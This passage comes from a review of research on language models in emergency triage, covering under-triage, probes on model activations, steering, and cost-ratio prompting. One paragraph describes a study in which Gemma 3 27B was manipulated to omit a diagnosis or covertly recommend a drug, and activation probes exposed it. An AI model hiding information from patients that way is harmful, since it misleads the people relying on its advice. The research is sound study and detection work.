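| Gemma-4-12B | 58% | 45% |

GLM-4.7-Flash obtained the most facts but also under-triaged the most patients when given a complete conversation. This suggests that asking good questions and drawing the right conclusion from the answers are different abilities.

These rates are not comparable with the 3.3% that Sax and colleagues reported for nurses in California, which counts only patients who later needed a critical intervention. Zhu and colleagues counted every patient whom a model rated less urgent than the recorded level, including those it placed at level 4 instead of level 3 because it expected one kind of test instead of two. Their dataset also has far more high-urgency patients than a normal emergency department.

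The size of the errors is more informative than the total number. Zhu and colleagues counted errors of at least one, two and three triage levels, and the ranking of the models changed with the cut-off. Qwen3.5-9B under-triaged fewer patients overall than GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, but those two models made fewer errors of multiple levels than several of the open models. A hospital that cares most about patients in immediate danger could reasonably prefer a model that makes more errors in total but fewer large ones.

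Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated confidence could help identify its worst errors, in which it assigned level 4 or 5 to patients recorded as level 1 or 2. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more so. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in these errors, so sending their low-confidence cases to a nurse might catch some of them. For the other models, the same safeguard would miss many of these patients.

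### Facts that arrive but do not change the answer

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, examined how models use facts as they come in. Six models read nurse-patient conversations and gave a triage level at five points, the first after four turns, when the patient has stated the main complaint. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from patient records, and 50 came from emergency clinicians.

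When the models were given a complete written record, their agreement with the correct level was moderate to good, with weighted kappas of 0.59 to 0.70. Agreement was lower at every point in a conversation and did not improve significantly as the models received more of it. Deleting the opening turns changed the models' answers throughout the conversation, but deleting later turns made almost no difference. Longer reasoning before answering did not solve the problem.

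The later turns contained useful information. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could identify warning signs in them, and found more in urgent cases than in mild ones. Yet the probability that the four open models assigned to the correct level fell as the conversation went on, ending on average at between about a half and a sixth of its value after the opening turns. In Zhu and colleagues' data, by contrast, a simple statistical classifier became more accurate as facts accumulated, which also suggests that such facts can improve a triage decision.

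In another test, the models and three clinicians could wait for more of the conversation before choosing a triage level. The clinicians waited longer, and their kappas on 50 simulated conversations were 0.89 to 0.94, while the best model's was 0.30. Agreement as high as the clinicians' is unusual in triage, so these conversations were probably clearer than real ones. If so, the models did poorly even on easier cases, but the gap could be smaller with real patients because clinicians would do worse.

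### Members of the public

The randomised trial by Bean and colleagues provides the best evidence of what happens when models get the facts from ordinary users. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. They also did no better than the control group at choosing where to seek care.

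Some participants left out important details, as real patients do, but this explains only part of the loss. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), the models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but this did not influence the participant's final decision. Ranji also points to users who misinterpreted a model's first answer and to models that focused too narrowly on a single term, much as Srirag and colleagues' models stuck to the opening complaint.

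Better questioning would help with missing details, but it would not help a participant who had already received the right answer and failed to recognise it among several others. That participant would need clearer advice. The hedged answers in AcuityBench also lacked clarity.

### Is the main problem finding the decisive fact?

In a July 2026 perspective article that presents no new data, Sivanathan and colleagues discuss chatbots that triage the public with little or no clinical supervision. They argue that these models have enough medical knowledge but do not look for the fact that would change the decision. Training teaches a model to produce probable text and answers that people like. Neither goal reflects how much worse it is to miss a catastrophe than to order an unnecessary scan. The problem does not show up in benchmarks because they supply complete histories.

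In one example, a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, which suggests a bleed around the brain. The chatbot does not ask how quickly it peaked, and assigns her to routine follow-up.

The cost rule from earlier shows why treating a patient's silence as a "no" is a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of patients with such a headache have a bleed, and that the pain peaks within seconds in 90% of those with a bleed and 10% of the others. The probability of a bleed rises to about 16% if she reports a sudden onset, falls to about 0.2% if she denies one, and stays near 2% if nobody asks. At a cost ratio of 100 the threshold is about 1%, so she should go to hospital unless she has ruled out a sudden onset. A chatbot that treats her silence as a "no" would send her home. In practice, silence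 is weak evidence against a sudden onset, since some people who had one would have mentioned it, but a denial is much stronger evidence.

The question is worth asking because its two answers lead to different advice. Such questions are hard to choose, and Sivanathan and colleagues note that asking the most informative question at each step may be a poor strategy when no single answer is decisive. They also cite research in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%. But in a randomised study of 13,917 people, systems that conducted a structured interview produced better diagnoses than conversations led by the user.

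The strongest support for this argument comes from a cited study of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When models received only 20% of the patient history instead of all of it, the share of cases they identified as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. Their range of diagnoses did not widen either.

These systems are sometimes cautious when facts are missing, but not consistently. Models told the patient with possible ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones, the decisive missing facts. OpenEvidence sometimes declined to give a level for cases without measurements.

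Models also make serious errors when they have the decisive facts. ChatGPT Health under-triaged some emergencies even when the message included measurements. The models tested by Srirag and colleagues had the later symptoms but barely used them, and those tested by Zhu and colleagues under-triaged at least a third of patients after reading finished conversations. The older models in the trial by Bean and colleagues were given complete scenarios, so a failure to ask questions cannot explain why they chose the right level of care far less often than they named a relevant condition.

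Triage can fail at any of at least three steps. The model has to find the decisive fact, give it enough weight, and state the conclusion so that a patient acts on it. The argument about missing information applies best to chatbots for the public, because their users often leave things out. It applies poorly where a model reads a full record. In the medication reviews by Normand and colleagues, for example, most failures came from poor use of information the model already had.

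A direct test would let a model ask questions and give it scripted answers before scoring its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment in the field. If under-triage fell sharply once the model had the answers, Sivanathan and colleagues would be largely right; otherwise, better questions alone would do little for patients.

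## Risk detected inside the model but absent from its answer

When a model gives weak advice about an emergency, it may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected the danger but left it out of the answer. A model that missed the danger needs better training or more information, but if the model detected it, developers might only have to get it into the answer. Researchers have tried to tell these two failures apart by examining the calculations inside small models that anyone can download.

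### Reading a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, each with 3,584 activations per token.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Researchers run labelled cases through the model, record the activations at one layer, and find the weights that best separate hazards from harmless cases:

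P(hazard) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The model does not change. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain information that distinguishes hazardous cases from harmless ones. But the model may not use that information when it writes its answer, and the information may be little more than which words the case contains.

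A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that doesn't need labelled cases. It turns each list of the model's activations into a much longer list, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original list from the longer one. The entries in the longer list are called features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as medical vocabulary. Researchers can change a feature, pass the rebuilt activations back to the model and see whether its answer changes.

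### The 400 cases

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B and another small model on 400 cases. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained a hazard, such as an obstetric emergency, a drug interaction or a privacy problem. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians decided the correct labels.

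The models answered in free text, and a program searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and 40 of the 256 harmless cases (16%). A probe on one of Qwen's later layers separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but acts on only part of it, a gap they put at 53 percentage points.

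### Four attempts to correct the answers

If the information is already in the model, strengthening it might correct the answers. Basu and colleagues tried four ways of doing this.

| Attempt | Misses fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off named hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts (control) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising hazard features in a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
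| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concept experiment used the other model, Steerling-8B. The table gives its results for the physician-written cases only. Steerling passes its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts, which a user can turn up or down. The researchers adjusted the 20 concepts most closely linked to each type of hazard. Turning these concepts off fixed more misses than turning them up, which makes little sense if they work as their names suggest. Turning them off also lost more detections than it gained, and adjusting random concepts had much the same effect. Almost all the concepts had values near zero, so Steerling's answers probably depend mostly on other parts of the network.

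In their second attempt, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average level in correctly detected hazards, and then to twice that level. No case changed from missed to detected or from detected to missed. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. However, passing activations through an imperfect autoencoder would normally alter at least a few answers by itself, so the edit may not have worked as intended.

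Activation patching and the steering vector are nearly the same method, applied at neighbouring layers. Both push Qwen's activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. At strength 1, each fixed as many cases as it broke, and so did a push in a random direction. At strength 10, the steering vector raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 of 144 (56%), but the researchers ran out of computing time to test a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, a random push broke more answers than it fixed, so the steering vector's effect is probably specific to its direction.

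Even this best result may be too favourable, because the researchers tested the vector on the same hazards they used to calculate it. The published comparison also leaves out the harmless cases. If steering with the vector made Qwen recommend a doctor to everyone more often, it would also have increased false alarms, as lowering a threshold does.

### How large the gap is

The 53 points come from subtracting a sensitivity of 45% from an AUROC of 98%, but these are different kinds of measure. A system with an AUROC of 98% can still miss half of all emergencies if its threshold is too high.

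Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, while Qwen's answers were right for 70%. The probe made about 15 errors, and even if all 15 were missed hazards, it would have caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%.

The phrase search also made Qwen look worse than it was. The search looked for "call your doctor", but Qwen was advising a care coordinator and often wrote that someone should contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better search raised Qwen's measured sensitivity to 73%. The difference in sensitivity between the probe and the answers is therefore still substantial, at about 17 to 27 points.

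The correction attempts relied on the original search. If the better search kept all 65 original detections, about 40 of the 79 "misses" were answers that already recommended action. Some "fixes" may have changed only the wording, and the steering vector may partly represent that difference in wording.

Another concern is that 132 of the 144 hazards came from the physician-written vignettes, so a probe could do fairly well just by telling vignettes from real messages. Calling every vignette a hazard and every real message harmless would be right for 80% of the cases, with an AUROC of 0.83. The probe did better, making about 15 errors in total, so it must have classified at least 185 of the 200 vignettes correctly.

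The probe might still have relied on vocabulary. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the lowest layer, where the model has done very little processing. The probe used activations averaged across the whole input, and at that layer this average is little more than a record of the words. One physician wrote all the vignettes and may have used different words in the dangerous and harmless ones. A classifier based only on word counts would have tested this, but the study did not include one.

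*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) made that comparison on a related problem. The study asked 22 open models to grade, on a four-level scale, how well research supports a medical claim. The models' stated grades were right about 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while probes on their activations were right 47% of the time. This gap may not reflect hidden knowledge, because a classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a median of 0.72 for the probes, and adding the activations to the word counts did not help. The probes also did no better than chance on claims graded under a different system from those used in training.

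So a probe can outperform a model's answers without reading anything deeper than vocabulary. Whether that happened with Qwen is unknown.

### Where the urgency signal fades

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested whether information about urgency is still present in a model just before it answers. They gave three open models the 60 baseline cases from the ChatGPT Health study, rewritten as patients' messages. Each model answered the cases once with a letter and once in free text. They then trained probes on sparse autoencoder features to identify the 28 cases for which emergency care was an acceptable answer. The table shows the probes' AUROC on the case text and at the last token before the answer.

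| Model | Case text: letter / free text | Before the answer: letter / free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.49 |

The formats match closely on the case text largely because the instruction to choose a letter came after the case. These models process text from left to right, so the instruction could not affect the activations on the case text.

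The scores near 1 are also too optimistic. When the researchers tested a probe on one version of a case, with or without measurements, the training set still contained the other version, which has the same correct answer. A probe would have scored perfectly just by matching the two versions.

The drop before the answer is more informative, although in Gemma 3 4B it was small enough to be due to chance. It occurred in both formats, so it cannot by itself explain why a model's advice changes with the format.

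A model may also retain information that a probe fails to detect. Just before Qwen3-8B answered, the probe did no better than guessing, yet 75% of the model's letter answers were acceptable, compared with 63% if it had always advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Information about urgency therefore probably still reached the answer, in a form or at a layer that the probe did not detect.

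Other results suggest that some errors arise when the model chooses an answer letter. Features that respond to medical content were active on the case text but inactive at the last token before the letter, where features linked to the answer instructions dominated. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues shuffled which letter stood for which option, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, close to its 72% in free text. This model seems to have matched some correct judgments to the wrong letters.

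The researchers also removed the features most closely linked to the letter format and pushed the activations towards the free-text pattern. These interventions changed at most 2 of 60 letter answers, but both were small relative to the activations, so the experiment was a weak test of whether the signals cause the format effect.

### Small open models and frontier models

On written cases, classifiers trained on the activations of small open models can extract more information about urgency than the models' answers convey. It is much less certain that the models assess the danger and then fail to act on that assessment. Attempts to push the information into the answers mostly failed, which could mean that the classifiers were detecting only vocabulary or that the methods for changing the answers were too crude.

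*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) offers some evidence that activations can reveal what an answer leaves out. Researchers manipulated Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model, so that it would omit a diagnosis or covertly recommend a drug. A tool that translates activations into plain language exposed the manipulation more often than the answers did. But this result is a poor guide to models that make ordinary mistakes, because this model was made to hide something.

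Nobody outside the companies can repeat these tests on the leading commercial models, because the companies provide access to the models' text but not their activations. The models' written answers sometimes show a similar mismatch, as when ChatGPT Health named ketoacidosis as the probable illness but did not send the patient to hospital. In such cases, the danger can be detected from the text without a probe.

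*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports the same pattern in a different task, where models answer using retrieved documents. Larger open models nearly always acknowledged the danger in their output before giving a dangerous answer. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B predicted danger with at most 65% accuracy, far below the result on the 400 triage cases. Probe performance evidently varies a great deal with the task.

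### Using a probe as a separate alarm

Basu and colleagues suggest instead using a probe as an independent monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person, which would avoid the problem of correcting the model. On their 400 cases, the probe would have caught at least 64 of the 79 hazards that the phrase search counted as missed, with at most 15 false alarms. But a clinic would use the probe on real messages, and its 15 errors could include all 12 hazards in the real messages among the 400 cases.

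McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a similar alarm on kinds of text it had not been trained on. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The training messages were synthetic, while the tests included medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, and social media posts about mental health. The average AUROC was about 0.92, far better than a classifier based on word statistics, so activations can carry information about risk that word choice does not. However, a high-stakes conversation is not necessarily urgent. The evidence is also limited because GPT-4o supplied the labels and the researchers removed ambiguous cases.

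The probes missed more high-stakes cases when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of those cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with 50 hazards, it would catch about 21 hazards, miss 29 and raise 10 false alarms. The probes also did worse on the mental health posts than nearly all the language models they were compared with. Single words or phrases could mislead them. One probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score in a dangerous situation.

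Harmless messages that sound dangerous are a problem for other probes too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests to chatbots, and they flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also did not carry over to another. Patients' messages could cause similar errors, because someone frightened by a tension headache may use the same words as someone with a bleed around the brain. A clinic would have to set the threshold on its own messages, using its own cost ratio.

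McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes only as a first filter, with a more capable model or a person checking what they flag. In that role, a false-alarm rate of 20 to 40% may be acceptable, and the probe catches far more high-stakes conversations than it would at a lower rate. The probe's main advantage is that it reuses calculations the model has already made, so it needs about a millionth of the computing power of a separate language model. But asking Llama 3.3 70B whether a conversation was high-stakes gave slightly better results than the probe on the same model's activations.

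Computing costs matter much less to a clinic with a few hundred messages a day than to a company that screens millions of conversations. For the clinic, the expense of asking a model a second question is small compared with the harm of a missed emergency. The clinic should first test a second question and a word-count classifier on its own messages. If either catches as many hazards as a probe for the same number of false alarms, the clinic has little reason to use the probe.

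## The cost ratio a model applies and whether it can be changed

A model can also rate an emergency as fairly likely and still advise waiting, because it recommends emergency care only above some higher probability. That threshold implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone chose it. If a badly placed threshold causes the misses, adding a sentence to the prompt might correct them. Yamin and colleagues tested this on the cases from the ChatGPT Health study, and it worked for many recent models. Liu and colleagues tried something similar with older and mostly smaller models, and it usually failed.

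### Inferring the ratio from a model's answers

Yamin and colleagues gave each model a patient's message and asked for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the patient needed emergency care now. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same message and asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. Neither question mentioned costs. Because the conversations were separate, the model could not adjust one answer to fit the other.

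The researchers then looked for the threshold that best explained the yes and no answers. Suppose a model answers yes for patients it rated at 25%, 40% and 80%, and no for patients it rated at 5%, 10% and 15%. Its threshold, t, lies between 15% and 25%. Solving the threshold formula for the cost ratio gives (1 − t) / t, so this model behaves as though a miss is between 3 and 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

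Real answers are less tidy, and a model may say no at 30% and yes at 20%. The researchers therefore fitted a curve for the probability of a yes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had developed the method in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, an earlier study of diagnosis by the same group. For two options, it amounts to:

P(yes) = σ(p × C_FN − (1 − p) × C_FP)

Here p is the model's stated probability, C_FN and C_FP are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, and σ is the function used earlier for probes. At the threshold, the two expected costs are equal and the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. The fit finds the costs that make the model's actual answers most probable. Only the ratio of the costs is meaningful, because doubling both makes the change from no to yes more abrupt without moving the threshold.

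Models' answers are unreliable when they are asked which cost ratio they use. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues asked four model versions for their cost ratios and checked the answers against the models' decisions. The stated costs predicted between 24% and 58% of a model's decisions, while the fitted costs predicted between 61% and 82%.

The method also assumes that the stated probability captures what drives the decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. If the stated probability contained everything a model had inferred about a patient, also knowing its decision would not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. A statistical test found some extra information in the decisions for every combination of model and disease, but the amount was often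 small. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and in several combinations it did not help. A fitted ratio is therefore an approximation, and a better one for stronger models. In the triage study, a single threshold per model reproduced roughly 80 to 100% of the decisions.

### Defaults on the triage cases

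Yamin and colleagues tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning (text a model may generate to work through a problem before it answers). Their main analysis used 576 case versions, including the 64 emergencies, and left out the other 384, which were borderline.

All the models ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for the four in the main comparison. When the prompt gave no cost ratio, the other model families caught 94 to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28%. ChatGPT Health caught 48%, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The researchers conclude that these differences come mostly from where each system sets its threshold and much less from how well it recognises emergencies.

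The high AUROCs are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. The 64 emergencies come from only four vignettes, so the score mainly measures whether a model ranks those four above 32 others. Leaving out the borderline cases also made the ranking easier. A second analysis added the borderline cases and the later textbook cases, 1,248 in all, and counted the borderline ones as emergencies. The AUROCs fell to between 0.86 and 0.94, which is still good, but many of its "misses" were advice that the original physicians had accepted.

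The default ratios don't depend on the physicians' labels, because they are fitted only to a model's decisions and its own probabilities. They ranged from moderately to strongly cautious and changed with the level of reasoning, so a developer who turns reasoning down to save money may unknowingly change the model's decision threshold. A hospital that installs a model without testing its ratio accepts a trade-off between errors that its staff didn't choose.

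The ratio can also change with the prompt. Yamin and colleagues let models decline to decide in the diagnosis study, and found that some declined almost every time. Adding a probability to the prompt made the models more decisive and changed their fitted ratios considerably, so a ratio measured with one prompt may not apply to a product that uses another.

### Whether a high threshold explains ChatGPT Health's misses

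Yamin and colleagues argue that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage reflects an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals. They could not test this directly because the January 2026 version is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its instructions or safeguards, so they used GPT-5-mini, the product's reported base model. Of the models they tested, GPT-5-mini with medium or high reasoning agreed most often with the product's published decisions.

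When the prompt set the cost of a miss at five or ten times that of a false alarm, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. This is encouraging for anyone trying to fix such a system. But a preference between the two errors cannot explain why the system performed worse before, because catching more emergencies with the same number of false alarms is better at every cost ratio.

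ChatGPT Health also fell below GPT-5-mini's ROC curve, which means that a threshold on GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have applied a single consistent trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms.

GPT-5-mini's default is another difficulty, because its fitted ratio was on the cautious side, like those of the other models. One possible explanation is that the ratio is measured on the model's own probability scale. Suppose a model refers everyone it rates above 20%, which implies a ratio of 4, but gives the man with asthma only 15%. It would send him home despite its cautious ratio, because its probability estimate was too low. Alternatively, something in the product, such as OpenAI's instructions, may have made it more reluctant to refer than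 its base model.

ChatGPT Health's errors with milder cases do not fit a single threshold either, since it often told patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. The analysis leaves out those errors because it counts only whether the advice was to go to an emergency department. A four-level scale has three boundaries, and a system can be too cautious at the lowest and not cautious enough at the highest. Describing ChatGPT Health would take at least two cost ratios, and correcting it might require moving those two boundaries in opposite directions.

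The form of the question also differed. ChatGPT Health had to choose among four levels, whereas these models had to answer yes or no to whether the patient should "be admitted to the emergency room now". Naming the emergency room may itself make that option more prominent. AcuityBench showed that a model's advice can become less urgent when it answers in conversation, so a ratio inferred from yes-or-no answers may be more cautious than the one implied by the advice users receive.

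A threshold that was too high may still have contributed to the misses, since the product had few false alarms and many misses, but the evidence does not establish that it was the main cause. An instruction to prioritise safety would be easy to test.

### Stating a ratio in the prompt

Yamin and colleagues tested whether models would adopt a given cost ratio by adding one of seven ratios to the yes-or-no question. The ratios ranged from a miss being 100 times as bad as a false alarm to the reverse. They then fitted a ratio to the models' new decisions and compared it with the one they had requested.

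| Model | Least reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Close to the stated ratio | Close to the stated ratio |
| GPT-5-mini | Hardly moved | Close to the stated ratio |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | Hardly moved | Close to the stated ratio |
| Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 | Right direction, but too little | Right direction, but too little |

The Claude models came close to the requested ratio over most of the range and fell short mainly at the extremes. This matters for a hospital that wants a miss to count 100 times as much as a false alarm, because a model that adjusts too little will miss emergencies the hospital meant it to catch. The hospital could compensate by asking for a more extreme ratio than it wants, but it would need to test the result.

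The researchers describe their instruction as ordinary language of the kind a clinical service might use. The published prompt is more technical. It includes a cost for each error, a statement that the model has training in decision analysis, and an instruction to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. A model that reasons first can treat this as arithmetic by working out the threshold, estimating the probability and comparing the two. That would explain why reasoning helped GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek so much. Giving the threshold directly, for example 0.09 instead of a ratio of 10, produced similar results, so calculating the threshold was probably not the only obstacle for the models that failed, which also had to apply it.

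Cost prompts had worked less well in the diagnosis study. GPT-5 moved away from the requested ratio in 12.5% of the settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did so most often. The diagnosis tasks had a third option, declining to decide, which carried its own cost, and the patients' data were less clear-cut than the triage vignettes.

### The mirror test

Liu and colleagues turned the records of 768 women in a public diabetes dataset into short descriptions, each with eight facts such as age, blood glucose and body mass index. They asked four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to classify each woman's risk of diabetes in one word, HIGH or LOW. Each prompt stated one of 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, and the researchers worded the ratio in three ways.

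Without a stated cost ratio, all four models leaned towards HIGH, flagging 88 to 98% of the women with diabetes but also 51 to 72% of those without it. When the prompt gave both errors the same cost, all four leaned less towards HIGH, as expected if they weighted a miss as the worse error by default.

The mirror test checks whether a model also responds to which error the number applies to. The model should shift towards HIGH when a miss goes from twice to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and towards LOW when a false alarm goes from twice to 20 times as bad as a miss. A model that shifts the same way in both cases is responding to the larger number and not to which error it applies to.

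The researchers measured the model's lean toward HIGH or LOW from the probabilities it gave those words, so they could detect changes too small to alter the answer. A model passed with a given wording if its lean moved in the right direction in both comparisons for most patients. The table shows the share of patients for whom it did. The "original" wording stated the cost of a false negative as a multiple of the cost of a false positive. Variant A described a miss as N times "as costly" as a false alarm, and variant B described it as N times "more serious".

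| Model | Wording | Miss made more costly: moved towards HIGH | False alarm made more costly: moved towards LOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Original | 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Variant A | 62.4% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Variant B | 19.8% | 97.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Original | 94.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Variant A | 74.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Variant B | 0.3% | 37.4% |
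| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 88.7% | 6.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 90.9% | 10.7% |

Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed, and both paired a larger model with the original wording. The two smaller models usually shifted their answers in the same direction whichever error became more costly. When a miss became more costly under variant B, Qwen 2.5 32B did nearly the opposite of what it was instructed to do, moving only 2 of the 768 patients towards HIGH.

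A second test checked whether the answers followed the order of all five ratios on each side, and it gave much the same result. In the two combinations that passed the mirror test, the answers were in the correct order on both sides for 78% and 85% of patients. No other combination exceeded 38%.

The count of 2 in 12 somewhat understates how well the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, did. When Liu and colleagues compared a ratio of 10 with a ratio of 2, instead of 20 with 2, it passed with all three wordings, though one of the results was close to even. But a move of any size in the right direction counts as a pass. Even in the two larger models, prompts with opposite priorities led to similar rates of hits and false alarms.

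Adding a plain hint to err towards HIGH or LOW in uncertain cases spread those rates further apart, but the size of the cost ratio still had no clear effect. A hospital using such a model might therefore make it more cautious, but could not expect it to respond differently to ratios of 5 and 20.

Probes could decode both the patient's risk and the direction of the stated costs from all four models' activations. The result for costs is unsurprising because the prompts differed in wording. In Llama 3.1 70B, a larger number in the stated costs changed the activations in mostly the same way whichever error it applied to, which helps explain the failed mirror tests.

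### Why the studies reached different conclusions

Model size explains part of the difference. In the diabetes test, only the two larger models ever passed the main mirror test, and GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, followed stated ratios even with minimal reasoning. But size is not sufficient, since DeepSeek V4 Pro, a frontier model, hardly adjusted to them when its reasoning was off.

Reasoning probably matters more, and the studies largely agree on this. Liu and colleagues required a one-word answer and tested no reasoning models. In the triage study, most models that answered without reasoning also failed. Nobody has yet reported a fair comparison, which would mean running the mirror test on the same model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning on and off.

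The tasks also differed. Most triage vignettes describe a patient who clearly does or does not have an emergency. The diabetes records are much more ambiguous, and even ordinary statistical classifiers reach an AUROC of only about 0.83 on them. A model is more likely to apply a threshold well if it can form a clear estimate to compare with the threshold. The triage study also didn't test paraphrases of its cost instruction, and the diabetes study suggests that rewording such an instruction can undo its effect.

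Research on general-knowledge questions also supports caution about reasoning. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and none for declining to answer. The models hardly declined more often as the penalty rose, even on very hard questions. The ten included GPT-5-mini and two versions of other models that reason before answering. When penalties were high, GPT-5-mini made the best choice given its own stated confidence only 26% of the time.

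GPT-5-mini followed stated costs in triage but ignored them here. One likely reason is that developers train models to be helpful, and here the model had to decline to answer, whereas both triage options count as answers. This matters for medical chatbots because saying "I can't tell from this, please be seen today" is more like declining than choosing yes or no.

Smaller open models had the same difficulty in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* by Moon (2026). The prompts told 12 versions of these models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them decline more often, but it changed the rate of declining by less than one percentage point when the prompt explicitly offered "I abstain" as a reply. Adding that offer raised the rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. A developer who saw that increase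 could easily conclude that the model was obeying the threshold, when it was only responding to the wording. Someone could make the same mistake in triage by adding a safety instruction, seeing more referrals, and not checking whether changing the cost ratio changes the result.

However, there is evidence that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four models to decline multiple-choice questions when their confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold. They found that the models did use their confidence, and that changing the activations linked to confidence in one of them, Gemma 3 27B, also changed how often it declined. But the models did not necessarily apply the threshold they were given. Moon notes that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions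 at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, so even a guess had a 25% chance of being right, and a model that followed the instruction would have declined almost none.

Given these results, a strong model with reasoning will probably shift its triage advice in the requested direction, but how far it shifts has to be measured for each model, prompt and task.

### Fitting a threshold outside the model

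A hospital can avoid relying on the model to follow instructions by making the final decision in separate software. The model supplies only a probability, and the software escalates every case whose probability is above a fixed cut-off. Yamin and colleagues propose choosing the cut-off from cases that local clinicians have reviewed. As an invented example, suppose clinicians review 500 cases, 25 of them emergencies, and try three cut-offs.

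| Cut-off on the model's probability | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 90 | 95 | 140 |
| 20% | 3 | 50 | 65 | 200 |
| 40% | 8 | 30 | 70 | 430 |

At a ratio of 5, the best of these cut-offs is 20%, and at a ratio of 50 it is 10%. The formula, which assumes accurate probabilities, gives about 17% and 2%.

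Clinicians still have to choose the ratio. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage benchmark for Nigerian primary care, uses different error costs for places where referral is easy and places where hospitals are nearly full.

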